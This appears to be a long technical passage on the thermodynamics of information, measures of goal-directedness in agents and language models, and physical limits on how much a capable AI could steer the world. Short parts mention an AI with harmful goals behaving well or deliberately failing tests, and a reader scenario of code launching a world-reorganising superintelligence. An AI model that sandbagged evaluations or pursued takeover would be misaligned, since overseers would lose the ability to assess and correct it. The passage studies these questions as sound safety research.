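Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, solved this problem with a barrier of 13 kT. They also ran a control experiment that raised and lowered the barrier in the same way but did not tilt the wells, so the particle could end up on either side and no erasure took place. When extrapolated to very slow cycles, the work was 0.71 ± 0.03 kT for erasure, against a predicted 0.69 kT, and 0.05 ± 0.03 kT for the control, close to the predicted zero. The comparison is strong evidence that the work is needed to reduce the number of possible states, not to move the barrier.

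Faster erasure takes more work on average. The fit by Jun and colleagues gives an average of about 2.1 kT for a 15-second erasure and 0.85 kT for a 150-second one. Some single cycles took less than the Landauer limit, and a cycle can even take negative work, because the limit applies only to the average.

A computation that erases nothing can release less heat than the limit of kT ln 2, even on average. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes an experiment that moved charge slowly through a resistor without losing any known information, and released much less than kT ln 2. The paper treats this as support for reversible computing, which avoids heat by never discarding intermediate results.

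### Engines that measure repeatedly

Szilard's demon starts each cycle knowing nothing about the molecule. A controller that measures often may already know something about the system, because the effects of its last action have not yet faded. Older bounds for such controllers use directed information, which depends on the entire history of actions. These bounds are hard to calculate and can overstate the work the controller can extract.

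Ruiz-Pino and Prados (2026), in *Entropic balance with feedback control*, keep only the controller's current setting. For a system in a repeating cycle, they prove that

work extracted per cycle ≤ kT × (I after − I before)

where I is the mutual information, in nats, between the system's state and the setting, just after and just before the controller updates it. The update lowers the system's entropy, given the setting, by the difference between the two. Over a full cycle this entropy returns to its starting value, so it must rise by the same amount between updates. The second law then limits the heat the system can absorb, and in a repeating cycle the work extracted equals the heat absorbed.

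A small engine shows the improvement. A particle has two possible positions, and the controller sets one of them 1.39 kT higher in energy than the other. Between measurements the particle settles into equilibrium, with a one-in-five chance of being in the high position. The controller then measures the particle and makes the measured position the low one. If the particle was in the high position and the sensor read it correctly, the particle's energy drops and the controller collects the difference. If the sensor is wrong, the controller may raise the particle's energy instead. All figures are in kT per cycle.

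| Sensor's error rate | Work extracted | New limit | Older limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 30% | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.05 |

The new limit reaches zero at exactly the error rate where the engine stops producing net energy. The older limit still allows a net energy gain at that rate, and even at an error rate of 30%, where the engine loses energy. In simulations of two more realistic engines, Ruiz-Pino and Prados found that the new limit predicted the break-even point accurately and the older one did not. The new limit assumes that the controller acts without significant delay. A separate bound, which subtracts the information that no controller could use, is exact if the sensor makes no errors and no outside force drives the system.

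Leighton and colleagues found a stricter limit on power for another engine, a heavy bead in a laser trap. Random collisions sometimes lift the bead, and the controller then raises the trap so that the bead keeps its height. The controller may do no work on the bead on average, so the energy stored by lifting it comes from heat. Let q be the heat extracted, in kT, and i the information used, in nats, both per relaxation time, which is roughly how long the bead takes to settle in its trap. Their bound is

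q + (q/w)² ≤ i/(1 + i)

where w measures the bead's weight relative to the trap's strength and the random motion. The second law alone requires only q ≤ i.

In the paper's example, w is 0.8 and the relaxation time is 0.8 milliseconds, so q can never exceed 0.54. The second law would allow this maximum with 0.54 nats per relaxation time, but under the new bound that much information yields at most 0.25 kT. Reaching 90% of the maximum takes at least 6.1 nats per relaxation time, and reaching 99% takes at least 68. The maximum itself needs an unlimited information rate, because the distance between the bead and the trap's centre would have to stay constant, and no finite rate can hold a noisy quantity exactly still.

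The passive entropy rate also gives a lower bound on the energy many controllers use. Keeping the noisy bit from the earlier example correct 99% of the time takes at least 6.5 bits per second, which at 300 K corresponds to about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ watts.

### Bits per joule

Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, propose two measures of how efficiently an agent uses energy. The first is learned structure per joule:

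I(memory after; environment | memory before) / energy used

The top line counts the new bits that the agent's internal state holds about which of a stated range of possible environments it is in. If the memory is as disordered at the end of each cycle as at the start, the number of bits cannot exceed the heat released divided by kT ln 2. At 300 K the limit is about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule. The proof starts from an existing limit on how much a learner can find out about its data for a given amount of heat. The agent learns about the environment only through the data, so by the data processing inequality the same limit applies to what it learns about the environment.

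Nobody knows how to list the possible environments for language models, so Takahashi and Hayashi use compression instead. They compare two Pythia models, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. The larger model saves about 0.45 bits per token, or 450 million bits over a billion tokens. They estimate that it took 4.4 billion more joules to train, which gives 0.1 bits saved per extra joule.

This figure is useful for comparing models on the same test, but not for judging how close training comes to the Landauer limit. A test of ten billion tokens would raise the figure to 1 bit per joule, although neither model would have learned more. Takahashi and Hayashi stress that the figure depends on conventions such as the length of the test.

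The second measure, empowerment per joule, is the largest value of

I(actions; later observation) / average energy used

over all ways of choosing the actions. It needs care when doing nothing is free. Suppose an agent can leave a lamp off at no cost or spend 1 joule to turn it on. If it turns the lamp on half the time, it gets 2 bits per joule. If it does so one time in a hundred, it gets 8, and one time in a million, 21. There is no maximum, because an agent that almost never acts still conveys a little information by staying idle. If the agent also uses 1 joule just to keep running, the best possible score is 0.69 bits per joule. Takahashi and Hayashi therefore recommend counting all the energy used during an episode, including computing and idling, and reporting the most empowerment available for each energy budget as well as the ratio.

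### An agent with blank memory

Both measures depend on the accounting boundary, which determines whose energy we count. Takahashi and Hayashi prove that an agent supplied with blank memory can learn any amount of information while releasing almost no heat inside the boundary. The agent starts with n memory bits set to 0, one for each unknown bit in the environment. It flips each memory bit whose matching unknown bit is 1, which makes the memory a perfect copy. Repeating the same flips would undo the copying, so the operation discards no information and Landauer's limit does not apply.

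An agent with three blank bits of memory can copy the spun dial's position and use the copy to turn the dial back to 0. The dial loses 3 bits of entropy, but the memory gains 3, so the total is unchanged. If the agent could do both steps slowly enough, it would release almost no heat. To reset the dial after another spin, it needs three more blank bits. Clearing the old ones releases at least 8.6 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at 300 K.

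Blank memory is therefore a kind of fuel. If a supplier clears the memory somewhere else, the supplier releases the heat, and the agent's bits per joule can be as high as we like. To compare a real system with the Landauer limit, we have to count the energy used to prepare its memory or require it to reuse the memory it has. We should also report how long the system took, since the dial example releases almost no heat only when it runs extremely slowly.

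### One option in a million

Suppose an agent selects one of a million equally likely options. This takes 19.9 bits, so at 300 K the Landauer scale is

19.9 × 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules

The minimum energy depends only on the number of options and their probabilities. It would be the same whether the options were six-digit codes for a bicycle lock or for a bank vault, because the calculation doesn't include what happens once the lock opens.

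The figure does not include the search for the right code. An agent that has to test many codes will use more energy in practice, but because computing can be reversible, thermodynamics sets no fixed minimum energy per test. Real hardware also uses far more than the limit. In 2014, Jun and colleagues put the lowest energy of a single switching operation at about 1,000 kT. Twenty such operations would take about 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, which is still negligible for almost any purpose.

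Producing the consequences of a choice also takes energy, but the agent need not supply it. In the earlier example, a 50-bit password lets an agent reset a million random bits. The password's Landauer scale is 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. Resetting the bits takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules, about 20,000 times as much, which the lock's power supply can provide.

Large changes in entropy can also be unimportant. Cooling a glass of water by one degree removes about 4 × 10²³ bits of entropy from the water, roughly 2 × 10²² times the number needed to pick the code to the vault. The energy available to an agent therefore limits how much physical disorder it can remove, but hardly limits how much its choices matter.

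## Testing whether a system is strongly goal-directed

Neither the energy a system uses nor the entropy it removes shows whether the system has a goal. A ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl gives off heat and ends up somewhere predictable, but it is not trying to get there. To find out whether a system steers strongly toward something, we can work through four steps:

1. Choose a candidate goal, stated as outcomes we can check.
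2. Compare how often the system reaches the goal with how often a baseline does.
3. Check whether the dynamics would lead to the same outcome whatever the system did.
4. Change the environment so that the old behaviour no longer works, and see whether the system still reaches the goal.

The natural candidate goal for the ball is "rest at the lowest point". If we divide the bowl into 64 patches and treat them as equally likely, the ball scores 6 bits every time. It fails at step 3 because it has no actions to choose between. It also scores zero if the baseline is where any ball would end up in the bowl.

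A thermostat passes step 3. Suppose a room stays within a degree of 20°C one hour in sixteen with the thermostat unplugged, and almost always with it plugged in. The thermostat then scores about 4 bits. If random legal moves beat a certain chess player once in a million games, a program that always beats that player scores about 20 bits.

Step 4 needs a change that stops the system's usual behavior from working. Recovering from a push is not enough, because the ball also rolls back when we push it up the side of the bowl. If we build a small ridge around the bottom, the ball stops behind it, although a short climb would take it to the lowest point. A thermostat copes with an open window by running the heater for longer, but if an electrician swaps two wires so that the heater runs when the room is warm, the thermostat overheats the room and never corrects the mistake. A good chess program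 wins from positions it has never encountered, but it usually cannot handle new rules unless someone programs them in.

Goal-directedness is a matter of degree and depends on how wide a range of changes the system can handle. Dovetail lists two further measures of an optimizer's strength. One is robustness, and the other is retargetability, which is how easily we can give the system a different goal. A thermostat is easy to retarget because we only have to turn its dial.

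Failure at step 4 is hard to interpret, since the system may not have noticed the change or may be unable to respond. Success is more informative. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that performs nearly as well as possible across a large set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate model of what causes what.

### Predicting choices from a goal

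MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, combine steps 1 and 2 in a single score. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may ascribe goals to a system if doing so helps us predict what it does. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is the amount by which a goal-based prediction of a system's choices beats uniform guessing:

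1. Pick the choices to explain and a utility function that the system may be maximizing.
2. For each average utility that some policy could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. This policy assumes nothing about the system except how well it does.
3. Use each of these policies to predict the system's choices, and keep the one that predicts best.
4. Average the logarithm of the probability it gave to each actual choice, and subtract the same average for uniform guessing.

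For a single choice, the policies in step 2 give each option a probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility). If β is zero, the agent chooses at random. As β grows, the agent chooses the best option more often, and when β is very large it almost always does.

The running example in the paper is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right, equally often, and runs one way or the other. Suppose it runs towards the cheese 90% of the time. The best predictor then gives the correct direction a probability of 0.9, and the score is

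0.9 log₂ (0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂ (0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits

A mouse that is right 80% of the time scores 0.28 bits per choice, and a perfect one scores 1. These bits measure the evidence that the mouse is seeking cheese rather than choosing by coin flip. After 20 choices, the mouse that is right 90% of the time has provided about 10.6 bits, which favour the cheese-seeking explanation by roughly 1,600 to 1.

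The score adds up over choices, so tasks with more choices allow higher scores. A chess program that always finds the single best of 32 legal moves scores 5 bits per move, or 200 bits over 40 moves. Comparing systems on the same task is therefore safer.

Unlike the saving in description length, MEG does not change if we double every utility, because the best β halves. It is zero if the system's choices cannot affect the utility. A deterministic agent gets the highest possible MEG if its choices are uniquely best, even though its effective empowerment is always zero once we know everything its choices depend on. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also gets the highest score, since its behaviour is just as easy to predict. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative for agents that do worse than chance.

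### When we do not know the goal

If we don't know a system's goal, we can take the highest MEG over a class of goals, such as every utility function on a chosen variable. In the mouse and cheese example, only three cases matter: the mouse wants the cheese, wants to avoid it, or doesn't care.

The table gives the resulting scores, in bits, for the four dial agents from the empowerment comparison and for an added agent that always sets the dial to 7. As before, the instruction names a position at random, and only the last agent follows it.

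| What the agent does | Goal: position 0 | Any goal about the final position | Any goal about the final position and the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the dial alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Turns it a random amount | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always sets it to 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Always sets it to 7 | 0.19 | 3 | 3 |
| Sets it to the position named | 0 | 0 | 3 |

MEG can distinguish an idle machine from one with a fixed goal, which empowerment could not, but only if the variables are chosen well. If a goal can also mention where the dial started, the idle agent scores 3 bits, because leaving the dial in place then counts as a goal. If a goal can mention the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues advise against scoring a language model on how well a goal predicts the text it writes.

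One test of the measure used CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares where an agent has to reach a corner without falling off a cliff, while a wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. As the agent was made to act at random more often, its score fell towards zero, whether the score was calculated for a known goal or an unknown one. A second test enlarged the target from one square to four and scored the best policy for each size. The score for the true goal fell as the target grew, because doing well at an easy task is weak evidence of pursuing it. The score for an unknown goal stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest target squares and so behaved as if those were its only goal.

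If an agent's choices today can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, the agent must appear at least as goal-directed toward tomorrow's state as toward next week's. An agent with a distant aim should therefore already show signs of steering, which could shorten a tester's wait.

Calculating MEG requires running other policies in the environment, so records of behaviour are not enough. A search over complicated goals may also miss the best one and so give too low a score.

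With few observations, we are more likely to make the opposite error and attribute a goal to a system that has none. If we watch the random dial-turner once and the dial stops at 5, the goal "position 5" predicts this perfectly and seems to provide 3 bits of evidence. We can guard against this by choosing the goal on some runs and scoring it on others, or by subtracting the bits needed to specify the goal. Picking one of eight equally plausible positions takes 3 bits, which cancels the apparent evidence.

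### Agents and devices

Uniform guessing is also an easy rival to beat. A toy car that turns right whenever it meets a wall is highly predictable, but we can explain it without mentioning a goal. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare a goal-based explanation with a mechanical one instead. Their "device" maps inputs directly to actions, while their "agent" chooses whatever serves its goal, apart from occasional mistakes. If both explanations start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

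P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

where each M is the probability that an explanation gave to the observed actions. It is an average over all the devices, or all the goals, that the explanation allows. A wide choice of goals therefore spreads the probability more thinly, and this charges for naming the goal.

The experimenters steered a triangle around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Its moves could be explained as those of an agent, which could be heading for any of the balloons, or those of a device, which could react only to what was directly in front of it and to its own last move. Even with that limit, the device could follow about 10¹⁴ different rules. The table gives the number of bits needed to describe the moves under each explanation, and the better explanation is the one with fewer bits.

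| What the triangle does | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 26.0 | 54.1 |
| Turns when it meets a wall | 29.0 | 65.7 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 120.5 | 103.9 |
| Heads for one balloon, then another | 93.0 | 43.7 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 204.3 | 207.9 |

A gap of 10 bits means odds of about 1,000 to 1, so most of these results are decisive. The triangle that took nearly twice as many steps as necessary still counts as an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach and simple reactions would rarely have led it there.

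The last two rows show that the result depends on which explanations the test includes. The triangle that switches goals midway counts as an agent only because the test allows for such switches. Without them, the agent explanation needs 132.9 bits, and the test classifies the triangle as a device. For random movement, the test gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device, even though both explanations need more than the 200 bits that uniform guessing would need.

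Of the three earlier examples, the thermostat is the borderline case, because its description as a device ("if it is cold, turn on the heater") is about as simple as its description as an agent ("it wants to keep the room near the set temperature"). Orseau and colleagues contrast this with the part of the Go program AlphaGo that picks moves without looking ahead. Describing that part as a device takes a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is a very short description. So a system that only reacts can still be much easier to understand as an agent than as a device.

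If we consider every possible device, one of them is a planning program with the goal written into it, which behaves exactly as the agent does. The device explanation can then do worse than the agent explanation by at most the length of that program, however long we watch. To fix this, the paper penalizes devices for the computing time they use as well as for their length.

### Unwilling or unable

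A weak chess player who tries hard gets a lower MEG than a strong one who is barely concentrating. To separate effort from ability, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, ask how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allow, even if it did badly. A score of 0 means it did no better than chance.

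It is difficult to estimate how well a model would do if it fully used its abilities. The researchers split each task into parts, tested the model on each part alone, and simulated how well it would do on the whole task if it performed just as well on every part. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm tall, and the model can measure it as often as it likes, with a typical error of 10%. In a separate test, the model only has to report the height of one block.

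Suppose there are four blocks. A tower of two picked at random averages 15 cm, and a tower of the two tallest averages 17 cm. A model's errors in the separate test imply that it could reach 16.8 cm, which is 1.8 cm above random choice. If its towers average 16.2 cm, only 1.2 cm above random choice, it scores 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67.

The other tasks were to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, to plan and build those towers, and to do both without being told the blocks' heights. During building, one action in five went wrong at random, and one reply in five contained an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The study covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs for each task and each number of blocks from three to five.

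Most models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to fall slightly short on tasks that involved measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and got four readings between 9.65 and 11.32 cm, too close together to rank reliably. It wrote that it should probably measure again, but built the towers without doing so and got them wrong.

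High ability did not always come with high effort. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified tower, but did no better than other models when they also had to plan it, so their goal-directedness was lower. The ranking of models was roughly the same across all four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, it also mostly matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down.

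Longer conversations might have explained the drop in performance. To check, the researchers led the Gemini models through the parts one at a time within a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, so length was not the main reason. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer did not matter, but encouragement did not bring it up to its full ability.

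These results support the distinction between willingness and ability, but "unwilling" may be too strong. A model can be good at each part of a task but poor at deciding when to move to the next. Developers may also have trained it to finish quickly, in which case stopping early serves another goal. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, although they found that models nearly always had the right general plan.

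### What newer models do

All eight models date from April 2025 or earlier, and the study left out models that reason at length before acting because they kept inventing the environment's replies. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a reasoning model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B. It had to find its way to a goal square on fully visible grids with varying numbers of walls.

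On the smallest grids, 97% of the agent's moves were optimal, against 79% on the largest. It made no mistakes in open grids, but only 67% of its moves in mazes were optimal. For step 4, the researchers reflected, rotated and transposed the grids and swapped the start with the goal, which changes the correct moves but not the difficulty. None of these changes made a significant difference, so the agent had not just learned to favour certain directions.

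Irrelevant objects did affect the agent's behavior. When it needed a key to open a door, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. With the door removed, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. Where two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, it collected the key 67% of the time, whereas an indifferent agent would do so about half the time. It reached the goal in 71% of these runs, compared with 76% without a key, a difference that could be due to chance. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the agent had learned from games that keys are worth having.

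The researchers also trained a small network to look for the agent's beliefs about the grid in its internal activity. The resulting maps were correct for about 70% of squares and usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions. On average, 58% of the agent's wrong moves would have been right on the grid shown in its map. Some of these mistakes may therefore reflect poor information rather than a weak goal. But several moves are often equally good on an open grid, so part of that 58% would occur by chance. Simple attempts to alter the internal map at a single layer did not change the agent's moves, so it is not clear that the agent was using this map to choose them.

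Stronger agents also have trouble persisting. *Push Your Agent* (2026) tests whether agents keep working until an outside check confirms that they have completed a stated number of items. Even leading commercial agents struggled when that number was high. These products add hidden instructions, memory and automatic retries to the underlying model, so the result applies to the whole product, not just the model.

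### Does success require a model of the world?

A system that still reaches its goal after we change its surroundings seems to understand them. A theorem in Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's 1970 paper, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", appeared to prove this.

Conant and Ashby's proof shows only that, among regulators that make the outcome as predictable as possible, the simplest always responds to the same state in the same way. They called this fixed rule a model, even though it may give the same response to every state. For example, an agent that always presses a button to reset the dial keeps it perfectly predictable, so by their definition this fixed response is a "model" of the dial.

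Later papers are fairly critical of the good regulator theorem. According to *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025), its premises are very unlikely to hold in practice. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) points out that the theorem covers only regulators that are not needlessly complicated. It proves a version that covers every good regulator but allows the model to be trivial. It also treats a model as a way for an observer to interpret the system, not as a property of the system alone.

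The Touchette-Lloyd theorem and the 2026 theorem on goal distributions give firmer conclusions, but only about an agent's information on the initial state. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a result about the dynamics. Their agent accepts many different goals, each a sequence of up to n sub-goals or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, it succeeds with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. Anyone who can ask this agent to pursue different goals can work out the environment's transition probabilities from its choices. If an action leads to a certain next state with probability p, the error in the estimate is at most

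√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose p is 0.3. An agent that achieves 90% of the best possible success on sequences of 101 sub-goals reveals p to within 0.07. An agent that achieves only 10% of the best possible success reveals p just as accurately if the sequences have 901 sub-goals.

The proof works by offering the agent bets:

1. Ask the agent to try the action ten times, and let it choose between two ways to win. It wins the first bet if the next state occurs at most r times, and the second if it occurs more than r times.
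2. Have it show its choice by its first move.
3. Repeat with different values of r, and note where the choice switches.

With p = 0.3, an optimal agent picks "more than 2" over "at most 2", because it wins that bet 62% of the time. It also picks "at most 3" over "more than 3", which wins 65% of the time. An optimal agent makes both of these choices only if p is between about 0.26 and 0.36, so an observer can infer that p is in that range. More tries narrow the range further.

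Richens and colleagues tested a version of this method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average. They became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer sequences.

The theorem doesn't apply to agents that care only about the next step. The same paper proves that such an agent can be optimal and still reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, though its proof requires agents that act at random to succeed more than half as often as the best possible agent. It also shows that a much smaller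 set of goals is enough.

These results improve on the good regulator theorem because they recover facts about the environment that an observer could check. They show that the agent's choices contain those facts, but not that the agent uses them to plan. They also apply only to agents with many goals. A chess program built only to win, or a thermostat that only holds a temperature, can perform very well without meeting this condition.

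### How the tests go wrong

A music box easily passes the first three steps. It plays its tune perfectly, random notes almost never would, and the tune stops if we remove the box. But if we bend one of its pins, it plays the wrong note at the same point every time. Its designer did the steering, and the box only repeats the result. The spring that pulls the dial to 0 can likewise score misleadingly high on entropy reduction and rare-valid lift, because they measure only outcomes.

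False negatives are probably harder to catch. The best way to play rock-paper-scissors against a skilled opponent is to choose each option equally often, which counts as having no goal under MEG. If the best probabilities depend on the situation, as in poker, the goal-distribution theorem can still show that the player uses information. For rock-paper-scissors, one way to detect a goal is to change the payoffs. If winning with rock counts double, a goal-directed player will change how often it chooses each option, while a random number generator will not.

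A strong optimizer can score low when it is tested against the wrong goal. For example, the agent in the table that always sets the dial to 7 scores only 0.19 bits for the goal of reaching 0. A strong optimizer may also score low if its circumstances change. Two policies that differ only in their first move may end up in different parts of the environment and get very different scores. Arghal and colleagues also warn that a system with harmful goals may behave well, or deliberately fail a test, if it expects to benefit.

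A low score is weak evidence that a system has no goal, because it means only that the goals we tried did not predict the choices we saw. A high score that persists when the environment changes is much stronger evidence that the system has a goal, because luck and simple mechanisms rarely explain such a score.

### Goal-directedness and danger

Many accounts of how AI could cause serious harm involve a system that pursues a goal by unacceptable means, such as deceiving people or acquiring resources. Everitt and colleagues call excessive goal-directedness a prerequisite for this behaviour. They add that acting ethically often means pursuing a goal only partially, for example by making money but not through fraud. A model that uses every ability it has to complete a task is therefore not always safer than one that holds back.

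A high score does not show that the goal is harmful or that the system can do much damage. A good thermostat is close to perfect at its task. For a language model, a high score toward the user's goal may just mean it is doing its job. The score also doesn't show whether the model would stop if the task required something harmful, so we have to test that separately, with tasks where the quickest route to the goal is one the model should refuse.

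*Just Do It!?* (2025) tests agents that operate a computer for what it calls blind goal-directedness. It uses a language model to judge whether the agent showed an undesired intention and, separately, whether it fully carried that intention out. A test that recorded only the damage would count an agent as safe if it tried to do something harmful and failed, even though greater ability would make the problem worse.

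## Estimating what a highly capable system could steer

How much a strongly goal-directed system could change depends on what it can reach as well as how clever it is. A rough estimate has four parts: what the system can sense, what its actions can transmit, how fast the world becomes unpredictable, and how much energy and computation the system has. Suppose an AI has sole use of one of the world's largest data centres and runs the best possible software.

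The power supply is the easiest part to estimate. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site as the largest AI data centre in November 2026, able to supply its computing hardware with about 1,037 megawatts. That much power would allow 3.6 × 10²⁹ bit erasures per second at the Landauer limit and 300 K.

Real hardware does far less. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) describes the second-largest site, which has 946 megawatts of power and can perform about 2.2 × 10²¹ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Each operation therefore uses as much energy as erasing 150 million bits at the Landauer limit. An ordinary circuit might discard a few hundred bits per operation, so engineers could make the hardware several hundred thousand times more efficient before reaching that limit. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, according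 to Takahashi and Hayashi, so New Carlisle's power supply would be enough for about 52 million brains.

Suppose the AI receives sensor data at 10¹² bits per second. The main European weather model has over 900 million grid points, according to Zhang, Sun and colleagues in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019). Five 16-bit numbers for every point would arrive in under a tenth of a second, but nobody has instruments at that many points. The connection would also be far too slow to describe even a small object completely, since one bit for each molecule in a litre of air would take about 800 years to arrive.

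Actions can matter even with much less capacity. An AI that can send 10,000 yes-or-no commands per second can send 36 million bits in an hour, and picking out one of eight billion people takes only 33 bits.

### How remote the ultimate limits are

Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), calculated how fast a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre could ever run. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E needs a time of at least πħ/2E to change into a clearly distinguishable state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. A computer can therefore perform at most

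2E/πħ

operations per second. If the kilogram's entire mass became usable energy, the limit would be 5.4 × 10⁵⁰. It makes no difference how many parts work in parallel, because dividing the energy among more parts slows each of them down.

This computer could store about 2 × 10³¹ bits, but only as radiation at 590 million kelvin, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, removing the errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the sun gives off.

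A kilogram of ordinary matter could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second if nearly every atomic nucleus stored a bit. That is over 10¹⁸ times the rate of Colossus 2, although Lloyd counts simpler operations. Moving data in and out would then be the bottleneck. At 10¹² bits per second, reading a memory of 10²³ bits once would take about 3,200 years (Lloyd gives a rounder 10,000). *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* lowers the speed limit for the one-litre computer a thousandfold for parallel computing and a billionfold for serial computing. Both limits are still at least 10²⁰ times the rate of Colossus 2.

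However, even these speeds cannot make up for a bad method. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd estimated that the whole universe could have performed about 10¹²⁰ operations so far. That is too few to try every combination of 400 on-off switches. But if each switch clicked when it was in the right position, anyone could find the correct combination in at most 400 flips.

### How influence fades with distance

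The AI's 36 million bits per hour limit its direct outputs. Its influence on distant events can only be the same or smaller. John Wentworth proved this for bits of optimization measured as KL divergence from a baseline. The result is a case of the data processing inequality, and the proof starts with the agent's actions A and their first effect M:

1. Compare the joint distribution of A and M with the agent and without it. The divergence between the two equals the divergence in A plus the average divergence in how M responds to A.
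2. The world responds to a given action in the same way whoever takes it, so the second part is zero.
3. Split the same joint divergence the other way, into the divergence in M plus a remainder that is never negative.
4. The divergence in M therefore cannot exceed the divergence in A. The same argument applies to every later effect.

Suppose an agent sends a yes-or-no message along a chain of people, each of whom gets it backwards one time in ten. Without the agent, yes and no would be equally likely.

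| People in the chain | Chance that the message is still right | Bits of influence left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 1 | 90% | 0.53 |
| 2 | 82% | 0.32 |
| 5 | 66% | 0.08 |
| 10 | 55% | 0.008 |

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes a kind of story that this result undermines. In the story, an AI in a sealed box says something that slightly changes the tone of voice its operator uses with the next person, which sets off a long chain of events that no human could have understood. If each event in the chain adds noise, the AI's choice of words soon has almost no effect on which outcome is likelier.

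The outcome may still be enormous, since bits do not measure how much is at stake. A chance remark might even change the result of an election, but the speaker is not steering the election if they cannot tell which remark helps which candidate.

Readers of the proof pointed out that the limit also depends on the baseline. The figure of 36 million bits assumes that the commands would be random without the AI. But a player who walks away from an online game sends no commands. Relative to that baseline, any deliberate keystroke has infinite divergence, so the theorem sets no limit.

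One reader imagined sending a server a few lines of code that start a superintelligence, which then reorganises the world. The sender would have contributed very few bits. Another reader replied that the sender would need more bits to choose the superintelligence's goal. That is correct, but if most of the likely goals would be disastrous, the sender could cause a disaster without choosing one.

The theorem also assumes that the agent acts only at the start of the chain. An agent that can check on events and intervene again adds new bits each time.

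### Why better measurements buy little time

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that chaos limits prediction for any AI, even one with unlimited intelligence. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Some error is unavoidable because instruments have finite precision and because heat and quantum effects disturb everything at small scales. Cutting the initial error a thousandfold extends a prediction by only about ten error-doubling times, since 2¹⁰ is roughly 1,000.

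In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023), of the research group AI Impacts, calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. An initial error the size of an atom becomes as large as the disks after 12 bounces. Measuring the position a thousand times more precisely would delay this by only about four bounces.

Weather is the standard example. In AI weather models, errors double in about 1.5 to 2.3 days, according to *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026). At that rate, a thousandfold cut in the initial error would add 15 to 23 days to a forecast.

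The real gain is probably much smaller. Zhang and colleagues put the useful range of forecasts at about 10 days, and found that a tenfold cut in the initial error would add at most five days. In their tests, 15-day forecasts that began with a tenth of today's uncertainty differed from one another almost as much as randomly chosen weather states for the time of year. Further cuts would help less, because errors in small features such as thunderstorms grow faster than errors in large weather systems. If each tenfold cut added half as many days as the one before, the gains would be 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, and would never total more than 10 days. Meteorologists call this the "real" butterfly effect, and many of them think it limits forecasts of daily weather to about two weeks.

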